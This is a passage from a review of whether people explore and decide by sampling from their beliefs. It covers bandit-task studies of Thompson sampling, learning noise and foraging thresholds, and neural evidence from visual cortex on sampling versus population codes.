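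*Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics* found that people combine demanding exploration strategies with simple ones, such as occasionally picking an option at random or trying whatever is new. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, a model in which people seek novelty predicted most people's exploration better than one in which they seek information. Novelty-seeking and information-seeking are hard to tell apart in a simple bandit task, because the option someone has tried least is usually also the one they know least about. People who seem to be responding to how uncertain they are about an option may instead be responding to how often they have tried it, which is much easier to keep track of.

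People can also avoid uncertainty. The review *Chasing Unknown Bandits* concluded that research with various bandit tasks supports the idea that people seek out uncertain options. But *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* found that people avoid the more uncertain option when they are very uncertain overall, perhaps because deciding what to explore is then too complicated. Neither a fixed bonus for uncertainty nor Thompson sampling with two options can reproduce this reversal.

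Alméras, Chambon and Wyart (2026), in *Competing cognitive pressures on human exploration in the absence of trade-off*, removed the reward for individual draws to study exploration on its own. In one condition, 27 people drew shapes from two sources to learn whether each gave mostly blue or mostly orange ones. They earned money only for answering a question about this at the end, which could come after 8, 12, 16 or 20 draws. The best strategy is always to draw from the source one is less sure about. People eventually did so, but they began by drawing several times in a row from one source and then several times from the other. When the same people had to collect shapes of a particular colour, this initial pattern disappeared.

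Thompson sampling predicts little about a task in which no draw is more rewarding than another, so this experiment isn't direct evidence against it. But the experiment does show that people can explore without relying on random sampling. For example, someone who tries one road for a week and then the other for a week may be following a plan.

### When the payoffs change

If the averages drift, a person becomes less certain about an option the longer they leave it untried. Suppose the traveller thinks the tunnel is 5 minutes slower than the bridge on average, and the belief about each has a standard deviation of 2 minutes. A Thompson sampler would take the tunnel 4% of the time. Now suppose each road's average can drift with a standard deviation of 2 minutes between trips, and the traveller uses only the bridge for the next eight trips. If those trips keep the standard deviation for the bridge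 at 2 minutes, the standard deviation for the tunnel still grows to √(4 + 8 × 4) = 6 minutes. The chance of trying the tunnel is now 21%, although the traveller still thinks it is 5 minutes slower on average. A softmax rule that ignores uncertainty would leave the chance unchanged.

In *Uncertainty and Exploration in a Restless Bandit Problem*, Speekenbrink and Konstantinidis (2015) had people choose repeatedly between options whose average rewards changed, and compared several models of their choices. A substantial number of participants seemed to weigh the probability that each option was the best. Thompson sampling selects each option with exactly that probability, but a person could produce the same pattern of choices by working out the probabilities and then choosing at random in proportion to them.

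There is also some evidence of directed exploration when rewards drift. Yan, König and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic prefrontal coupling coordinates adaptive decision-making*, studied 14 patients with epilepsy who chose among three options with changing chances of reward. The patients were more likely to stay with an option if it looked better than the others, and also if it was more uncertain.

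Both accounts assume that people track how uncertain they are, but people may not do this very accurately. An ideal learner should learn faster when averages change a lot, but more slowly when payoffs are noisy, because a noisy payoff is a poor guide to the average. *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* found that people did learn faster when averages changed more. But noise didn't slow their learning overall, and when the averages were fairly stable, more noise made them learn faster. They seem to have mistaken some of the noise for change. This is a problem for tests of Thompson sampling, because researchers usually calculate the width of people's beliefs by assuming that they learn ideally. If the calculated widths are wrong, researchers can miss sampling that is there, or attribute to uncertainty an effect that has another cause.

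In *Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks*, Zid, Laurie and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic challenge, doubting that people compare the options at all. In many models of foraging, an animal stays where it is until the food there falls below some threshold, then moves on without working out whether the next place is better. To see whether people do the same, Zid and colleagues had 258 participants turn over cards from two decks. Each ace earned two cents, and the proportion of aces in each deck changed unpredictably.

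Participants chose the better deck 77% of the time. They repeated 93% of choices that had produced an ace and switched after 39% of those that hadn't. For 118 of the 254 people analysed, the quality of the deck they had just used predicted whether they would stay with it. The quality of the other deck had a detectable effect on only 13 people. Only three stayed more when their own deck was good and less when the other deck was good, as someone comparing the two would. People also switched more when both decks were poor than when both were rich, as expected if they were using a threshold.

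This doesn't fit well with Thompson sampling, in which the chance of switching depends on both options. Zid and colleagues got the same result when they replaced the true proportions with the estimates of an ideal Bayesian learner. This check matters because an ideal learner might expect a deck it hasn't looked at for a while to be about average, and comparing the other deck with a constant is much like using a threshold. Simulated players who compared the decks did better than those who used a threshold, so the task didn't favour using one. In five experiments, a threshold model fitted people's choices better than standard reinforcement-learning models.

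The failure to detect an effect of the other deck in individuals is weaker evidence than it looks, because each person's data are noisy. In more than half of the participants, the same method also failed to detect an effect of the deck they were using. The comparison between models is more convincing, but the alternatives were reinforcement-learning models, so it doesn't show that the winning model outperforms a Thompson sampler whose belief about the neglected deck becomes more uncertain over time.

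### Noise that stays in memory

In 2019, Charles Findling, Valentin Wyart and colleagues argued that when people in changing environments seem to choose the worse option, most of the time they have updated their estimates imprecisely and are choosing the option that looks better to them. An experimenter who assumes perfect learning would mistake these choices for exploration or for randomness in the choice itself.

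The noise in this account grows with the size of the surprise. If the bridge takes 10 minutes longer than expected, the traveller's new estimate will contain about five times as much random error as after a 2-minute delay. The randomness in Thompson sampling depends instead on how wide the belief is. Late in learning, when a person is sure of the averages, one very unusual outcome should cause a lot of learning noise but hardly any extra spread in the draws.

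Learning noise may also explain part of the result with safe and risky machines. A safe machine produces no surprises after the first try, so it adds no further noise, while a risky machine keeps producing surprises that disturb the estimates. Choices between two risky machines would therefore look more random even if people never sampled from their beliefs. Gershman and Tzovaras recognize that poorer learning about risky machines could flatten the curve, and they take the success of the Thompson term as evidence that this isn't the full explanation. But none of the four models they compared included learning noise, and a term that tracks total uncertainty could easily pick up its effects.

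Lee, Rouault and Wyart (2023) fitted both sources of randomness at once in *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty*. They recruited two groups of 200 people and analysed data from 154 and 142 of them. Participants chose between two options under three conditions. In the first, the average payoffs stayed fixed during short rounds. The second was the same except that payoffs varied more around the averages. In the third, the rounds were long and the averages drifted. The researchers told participants in advance which kind of uncertainty to expect.

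Their model learns roughly as an ideal Bayesian would, but with an adjustable learning rate, noise in each update, and estimates that fade for options the person isn't choosing. It then picks an option by softmax. In every condition, the model needed both the learning noise and the softmax randomness, and simulations confirmed that the fitting method could separate the two. Learning noise that grew with the surprise fitted better than noise of a constant size.

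When the averages drifted, people chose more randomly but learned more precisely. That makes sense if precise learning takes effort, because each payoff provides more new information in a changing world and so justifies more of that effort. The two adjustments seemed independent, since people who made one strongly were no more likely to make the other. The second group of participants showed the same pattern.

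The results for choice randomness only partly support Thompson sampling. A sampler should choose more randomly when averages drift, because its beliefs are wider, and people did. More variable payoffs also leave beliefs wider, but Lee and colleagues found no more choice randomness in that condition than in the first. The softmax in their model ignores uncertainty, so any effect of wider beliefs should have appeared as a higher fitted value for choice randomness. The expected increase may have been too small to detect. The need for randomness in choice shows that learning noise can't explain all the variability in people's choices, but it doesn't show that the randomness comes from sampling from a posterior.

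The best way to tell the two apart is by the choices that follow. Suppose the traveller thinks the bridge is 4 minutes quicker than the tunnel on average. After one trip, an error in updating takes 6 minutes off that advantage, so the bridge now seems 2 minutes slower. The traveller takes the tunnel for the next two mornings. These trips give no new information about the bridge, so the error lasts until the tunnel is slower than expected or the memory fades. If the traveller kept using the bridge, with a learning rate of 0.3, the error would shrink from 6 minutes to 4.2, then 2.9, then 2.1.

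A Thompson sampler who draws a bad value for the bridge also takes the tunnel, but draws a new value the next morning. If the chance of choosing the tunnel is 30% each day and the beliefs barely change, the chance of taking it on both of the next two mornings is only 9%. Mistakes caused by fresh draws are therefore more scattered than those caused by learning noise, which come in runs.

Lee and colleagues' data fit this difference. People whose choices were more random switched options much more often (correlation 0.71). People with more learning noise were also less accurate, but they switched slightly less often (correlation −0.14).

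The two-pass method would give a cleaner test if no payoff came between the two choices. Someone whose only noise is in learning should then repeat their first choice, while a Thompson sampler with a 0.66 chance of preferring option 1 should change it 45% of the time. In these bandit tasks, however, every choice brings an outcome, so the person's belief changes before they choose again.

Dependent samples would complicate the test, since a chain that had moved only a few steps would usually lead to the same answer. A longer pause might help because the chain could keep moving while the person waited, whereas an error made in updating stays the same until the next payoff unless the memory fades.

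## Whether the brain holds a distribution to sample from

If a traveller takes the bridge on 70% of mornings because they act on samples, something in their brain must produce "the bridge is faster" 70% of the time. Neuroscientists have looked for such a process mainly in V1, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. Each neuron there responds most to edges of a particular orientation, and its response to the same image varies a lot from one showing to the next. One of the main disagreements between theories of the neural code is whether this variation is noise or something useful.

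### Three proposals

In *neural sampling*, which Hoyer and Hyvärinen proposed in 2003, the activity of a group of neurons at one moment is a sample from the posterior over interpretations of an image. Each neuron stands for a feature that might be in the image, and its activity gives the strength of that feature in the sampled interpretation. The activity moves from one interpretation to another over time and represents more probable interpretations more often, so it varies more when the posterior is wider.

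In a *probabilistic population code*, which Ma and colleagues proposed in 2006, the activity of a whole population of neurons encodes the parameters of a distribution. Suppose each neuron fires most for one height, its response falls off along a bell curve with variance T, and the preferred heights are evenly spread. If the spikes are independent, a burst of n spikes implies a bell-shaped likelihood. Its mean is the average preferred height of the neurons that fired, with each neuron counted once per spike, and its variance is T/n.

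More spikes therefore mean more certainty, and the brain can combine two senses by adding their spikes. If vision produces 16 spikes and touch produces 4 for the ridge that looks 58 mm tall but feels 52 mm tall, the average over all 20 spikes is 56.8 mm, the same as the average weighted by reliability. In this code, the variation from trial to trial is noise, and its variance stays proportional to the average response.

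A *summary representation* keeps much less, perhaps only a best guess and a confidence level. This proposal predicts that people will make avoidable mistakes when a decision depends on information they have discarded. It predicts little about variability in V1, because it concerns the stage at which people decide.

### What contrast does to variability

Orbán, Berkes and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex*, worked out what neural sampling predicts if V1 has this generative model of a small patch of an image:

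image = z × (sum of each feature × its strength) + noise

Here z is the contrast. With only one feature, a prior variance of 1 for its strength and a noise variance of 1, the posterior variance is

1 / (1 + z²)

This value is 1 for a blank screen, 0.5 when z is 1 and 0.1 when z is 3. It depends on the contrast but not on what the image shows. Raising the contrast should therefore make neurons less variable, while rotating an edge should change their average response and leave their variability much the same.

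Recordings from anaesthetized cats and awake macaques fit both predictions. In cats, the voltage across a neuron's membrane varied less at high contrast, even when the edge did not have the neuron's preferred orientation. Rotating the edge changed this variance only slightly. For the macaques, Orbán and colleagues used the *Fano factor*, the variance of a neuron's spike count divided by its mean. The Fano factor fell as contrast rose, even after they matched the mean counts, and showed no detectable change with orientation. A population code in which the variance is a fixed multiple of the mean predicts that the Fano factor stays constant when contrast or orientation changes.

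The researchers had little freedom to fit the model to these results. They set most of its parameters from natural image statistics, tuned only three to V1 recordings, and used the same values throughout. Festa, Aschner and colleagues (2021), in *Neuronal variability reflects probabilistic inference tuned to natural image statistics*, also found that variability in V1 reflects the statistical structure of what animals see.

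The results are evidence against codes with a fixed ratio of variance to mean, but not against every code that uses parameters. The size of the effect is also a problem for the sampling account, because the variance falls by less than half when an image appears, while a person's confidence about what they see can change by orders of magnitude. Orbán and colleagues reply that later stages of processing could amplify a small change in V1.

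The variability could also arise without a source of noise. *Where's the Noise?* reproduces key features of it in a deterministic network. This doesn't rule out sampling, since computers draw samples with deterministic random-number generators.

### Activity in the dark

Neurons in V1 also fire when there is nothing to see. If their activity consists of samples, this *spontaneous activity* should be samples from the prior, because there is no evidence to change it. This prediction can be tested because a prior that suits the world equals the average of the posteriors.

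In the traveller's case, the station reports a queue at the tunnel on 40% of mornings, and the posterior for the bridge is then 0.7. On the other 60% it reports nothing, and the posterior is 0.12/0.60 = 0.2. The average posterior is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4, which equals the prior. If the station began reporting a queue every morning regardless of traffic, a traveller who didn't know this would have an average posterior of 0.7, which would no longer equal the prior.

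Spontaneous activity should therefore resemble the average activity evoked by natural scenes, but not that evoked by artificial patterns, and the resemblance should grow as a young animal's visual system adapts to its surroundings. Berkes, Orban and colleagues tested this in *Evidence of statistically optimal inference and learning in the visual cortex*, using 14 awake ferrets aged 29 to 151 days. They recorded from 16 electrodes in V1 while the ferrets watched a movie or sat in complete darkness. Every 2 milliseconds they noted which electrodes had picked up a spike, which allows 65,536 possible spike patterns. They then measured the divergence between the distributions of these patterns during the movie and in darkness.

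In mature animals, the divergence was less than 1.5% of the minimum number of bits needed to encode the patterns, and it was significantly smaller than in young ones. The match depended on which neurons fired together as well as how often each one fired. According to *Learning probability distributions of sensory inputs with Monte Carlo predictive coding*, the group's full study, published in 2011, used 16 ferrets, about four in each age group, and added gratings and random noise as stimuli. Spontaneous activity was closer to the activity evoked by natural movies than to the activity evoked by either artificial stimulus.

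Michael Okun and others objected in 2012 that much of such a match between spontaneous and evoked activity could come from the whole population of neurons becoming more or less active together. They scrambled recordings from rat auditory cortex and cat visual cortex but kept each neuron's firing rate and the number of neurons active at each moment. The scrambled spontaneous and evoked activity diverged about as much as the real activity did.

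Fiser, Lengyel and colleagues (2013), in *How (not) to assess the importance of correlations*, replied that this comparison can't settle the matter. Two identical texts have identical letter counts, but that doesn't mean they share only their letter counts. The better test is to measure the divergence between scrambled spontaneous activity and real evoked activity. In the ferrets, this divergence did not fall significantly with age and stayed high in adults, so the match went beyond shared rises and falls in activity.

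In a response, Okun, Yger and Harris (2013) accepted this but pointed out that a simulated network with random connections and no learning behaves the same way. Its spontaneous and driven activity differed by 45 bits per second, and by 74 when they scrambled the spontaneous activity. The specific patterns matched because the network had the same wiring in both conditions. Fiser and colleagues answered that a random network would not explain why natural movies gave a closer match than gratings or noise, and that nobody had tested the network on this comparison.

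In ferrets raised with their eyelids sewn shut, spontaneous and evoked activity still grew more alike with age, which Okun and colleagues take as evidence that development matters apart from learning. But some dissimilarity remained in adults, which Fiser and colleagues take as evidence that visual experience improves the match. They add that their 2011 paper claimed only that the cortex adapts, whether through learning or development. Sampling would work just as well with an innate prior, so this part of the dispute does not refute the sampling account.

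The match also doesn't require sampling, which is a bigger problem. In *Where's the Noise?*, the deterministic network also learned sequences of inputs, and its spontaneous activity came to resemble the activity they evoked. The match isn't universal either. *Spontaneous and evoked activity patterns diverge over development* reports that the two became less alike as zebrafish developed, in a visual area of the brain called the tectum. It also cites work on adult cortex in which spontaneous activity reflected what the animal was doing and was unrelated to evoked patterns. However, the fish saw simple spots, and the theory predicts a match only for the kind of scene an animal has adapted to.

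### Reading uncertainty from a monkey's visual cortex

Researchers studying population codes have instead asked whether an animal's choices follow the uncertainty they estimate from its neural activity. Walker and colleagues (2020) had macaques judge whether a tilted pattern came from a narrow or a wide range of tilts, both centred on the same orientation.

In this task, the right answer for a given measured tilt depends on how uncertain the observer is. Suppose the two ranges are bell curves with standard deviations of 3° and 15°. An observer who measures tilt without error should answer "wide" for any tilt of more than 5.5°. If the observer's measurement error has a standard deviation of 5°, the cutoff rises to 8.9°, because a measured tilt of 7° could easily be a smaller tilt plus an error.

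The researchers trained an artificial neural network to turn the activity of many V1 neurons on each trial into a likelihood for every possible tilt. The width of this likelihood reflected the uncertainty in the stimulus, and the likelihoods helped predict the monkeys' choices from trial to trial. This is good evidence that V1 carries usable information about uncertainty, but weaker evidence that the monkey's brain represents a likelihood, since the artificial network computed the likelihood from the spikes. A change in attention could also alter both the neurons' activity and the choice.

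### Why the codes are hard to tell apart

Lange, Shivkumar and colleagues argue in *Bayesian Encoding and Decoding as Distinct Perspectives on Neural Coding* that the two camps have partly been answering different questions. In *Bayesian encoding*, the brain has its own generative model, and neurons represent a posterior over the variables in that model, such as the strengths of edges. In *Bayesian decoding*, researchers take the neurons' activity as given and ask what it reveals about a variable they chose, such as the tilt of a pattern.

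The same activity can fit both descriptions. Suppose a neuron's activity consists of samples of an edge's strength. The samples have a variance of 1 and average +1 when a pattern tilts right and −1 when it tilts left. If both tilts are equally common, the log odds of a right tilt after several independent samples are

2 × (sum of the samples)

One sample of 0.5 gives a probability of 0.73 for a right tilt, and ten samples that average 0.5 make it practically certain. A decoder only has to add up activity, as in a population code. Yet the samples still have a variance of 1, because the edge's strength is as uncertain as before. Lange and colleagues prove a similar result for a model of images with many features. In that model, a brain that samples the features also has a probabilistic population code for whatever the experimenter varies.

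People's skill at combining sight and touch shows that they take account of uncertainty in a task, but Lange and colleagues consider it only weak evidence that V1 performs inference in a general model of images. The ferret recordings provide more direct evidence about that model, but little evidence about how an animal decides which way a pattern tilts.

Researchers still disagree about whether expectations change activity in early sensory areas. In a *likelihood code*, these areas represent only the evidence, and later areas add the prior. In a *posterior code*, such as neural sampling, the early areas already include the prior. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Optimizing Experimental Design to Distinguish Probabilistic Neural Codes* (Kuo and Walker, 2026) shows that the usual experiments can't distinguish the two codes because the prior stays the same throughout. If the prior for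 the bridge is always 0.4, a posterior of 0.7 always means that the evidence favours the bridge by 3.5 to 1, so activity that encodes either number also encodes the other.

One proposed way to tell whether neurons encode the likelihood or the posterior is to train an animal in two contexts with different priors, signal which context applies, and show the same stimuli in both. For example, 80% of patterns might tilt right in context A and 20% in context B, and some patterns might be too faint to favour either tilt. Under a likelihood code, the neurons respond to such a faint pattern the same way in both contexts. A decoder trained to read the posterior directly from their activity must therefore give the same probability of a right tilt in both, at best 0.5, when the correct probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. A decoder that reads the likelihood and then applies the prior for the context gets both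 right. Under a posterior code, the decoder that reads the posterior directly does better, because the same activity can result from weak evidence in one context and strong evidence in the other, which makes the likelihood hard to recover.

Kuo and Walker call the expected difference between the two decoders the *information gap*. For the faint pattern, it is the divergence of the right answer from 0.5, or about 0.19. The gap is small if the priors are too similar, but if they are too different, the animal hardly ever sees the same stimulus in both contexts, which leaves little to compare. Experimenters can use the formula to find the best compromise before training any animals.

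So far, Kuo and Walker have tested the method on simulated neurons. A real experiment would have to account for the possibility that responses changed because of repetition, since neurons exposed to many right tilts in context A may become less responsive to them. The same difficulty arose in tests of predictive coding.

### What people keep when they decide

Even if V1 represents a whole distribution, it may not reach the stage at which people decide. Rahnev (2017), in *The case against full probability distributions in perceptual decision making*, lists five things that could reach it:

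- a single best guess
- a guess plus indirect clues to its accuracy, such as how attentive the person was
- a guess plus the strength of the evidence for it
- a guess plus the spread of the distribution
- the full distribution

Rahnev argues that the evidence rules out only the view that the brain holds a single guess. Combining sight and touch, for example, requires only a guess from each sense and a measure of its uncertainty.

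Rahnev also notes that one sample is just a single guess, but this mostly doesn't rule out deciding from one sample. People's use of priors is evidence against guesses based on the senses alone, but a sample from the posterior already reflects the prior. Confidence is harder to explain, because one sample doesn't show how much other samples would vary.

Yeon and Rahnev (2020), in *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives*, tested what people retain. They showed 32 people a grid of 49 coloured circles for half a second. There were 16 circles of one colour and 11 of each of the other three. In some blocks, people picked the most common of the four colours. In others, they chose between two colours, and learned which two only after the grid had disappeared.

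Someone who kept the evidence for all four colours could ignore the two that were no longer available and compare the rest. Someone who kept only the best guess would have to toss a coin whenever that guess was not on offer. People were right 69.2% of the time with four options. If they kept only a guess, they should therefore be right about

0.692 + ½ × ⅔ × 0.308 = 0.795

of the time with two, because two thirds of their wrong guesses would not be on offer. Yeon and Rahnev's fitted models gave these predictions, along with those for a second experiment in which ten people looked for the most common of six symbols:

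| | Four colours | Six symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with all options | 69.2% | 50.5% |
| Predicted with two options, keeping all the evidence | 84.2% | 77.5% |
| Predicted with two options, keeping only the best guess | 79.7% | 70.1% |
| Actual accuracy with two options | 78.0% | 71.6% |

The model in which people kept only a best guess predicted accuracy better for 26 of the 32 people in the first experiment and nine of the ten in the second. It also did better than models in which people kept the two or three strongest options. Two further experiments, one in which people made second guesses and one with three directions of motion, also indicated that most of the sensory information was lost before people decided.

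These results are a problem for the idea that people still have a full distribution when they decide, but less so for sampling. By the same calculation, someone who drew one colour from the posterior while looking at the grid, and kept only that colour, would also be right 79.5% of the time. The results do make it less likely that people drew a fresh sample once they knew the two options. A fresh draw restricted to those options would never do worse on average than keeping the old one, and would usually do better, because it would replace random guesses with informed choices.

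Defenders of sampling can also reply that a sampler never needs to hold an explicit distribution. Icard's small network produces rooms at the right frequencies but stores none of the probabilities. Orbán and colleagues make a similar point about the visual system, where higher areas could sample the answer to a question while lower areas sample the features of the image, so nothing would have to collect the samples into a histogram. This reply works while the image is still there to constrain the samples. If someone asks a new question after the image has gone, the brain must have kept enough information to continue sampling, and Yeon and Rahnev's results suggest that people keep very little.

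### From visual cortex to a single choice

Even strong evidence for sampling in V1 would not show that people choose by sampling. Samples in V1 represent edges and contrasts, and they change quickly. Orbán and colleagues treat membrane voltages about 20 milliseconds apart as independent samples, which would allow 25 samples in half a second. If each sample favoured the correct answer to a simple visual question with probability 0.7, a person who went with the majority would answer correctly 98% of the time. This is almost maximizing, so neural sampling is compatible with the experiments in which practised observers did much better than posterior matching allows.

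The number of samples is very uncertain, however. Measured by spike counts, independent samples arrive only every few hundred milliseconds, so about two fit into half a second. With two samples, the frequencies of choices match the posterior probabilities. But if many neurons represent the same feature, a single pattern of activity could contain several samples. Until researchers know how many samples are in the signal that later brain areas use, neural sampling makes no firm prediction about how variable choices should be.

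The traveller's choice is even further removed from these recordings. No one has found neurons whose activity alternates between "the bridge is faster" and "the tunnel is faster" in proportion to a person's beliefs, and no brain area is known to play the role in predicting a film's earnings or a man's life span that V1 plays in vision. To connect the two kinds of sampling, researchers would need to record such activity during a decision and show that its state when the person commits predicts the choice, even when the evidence and the person's posterior stay the same. Walker and colleagues' experiment comes closest, because it links fluctuations in neural activity to individual choices, but a population code with ordinary noise would also produce such a link.
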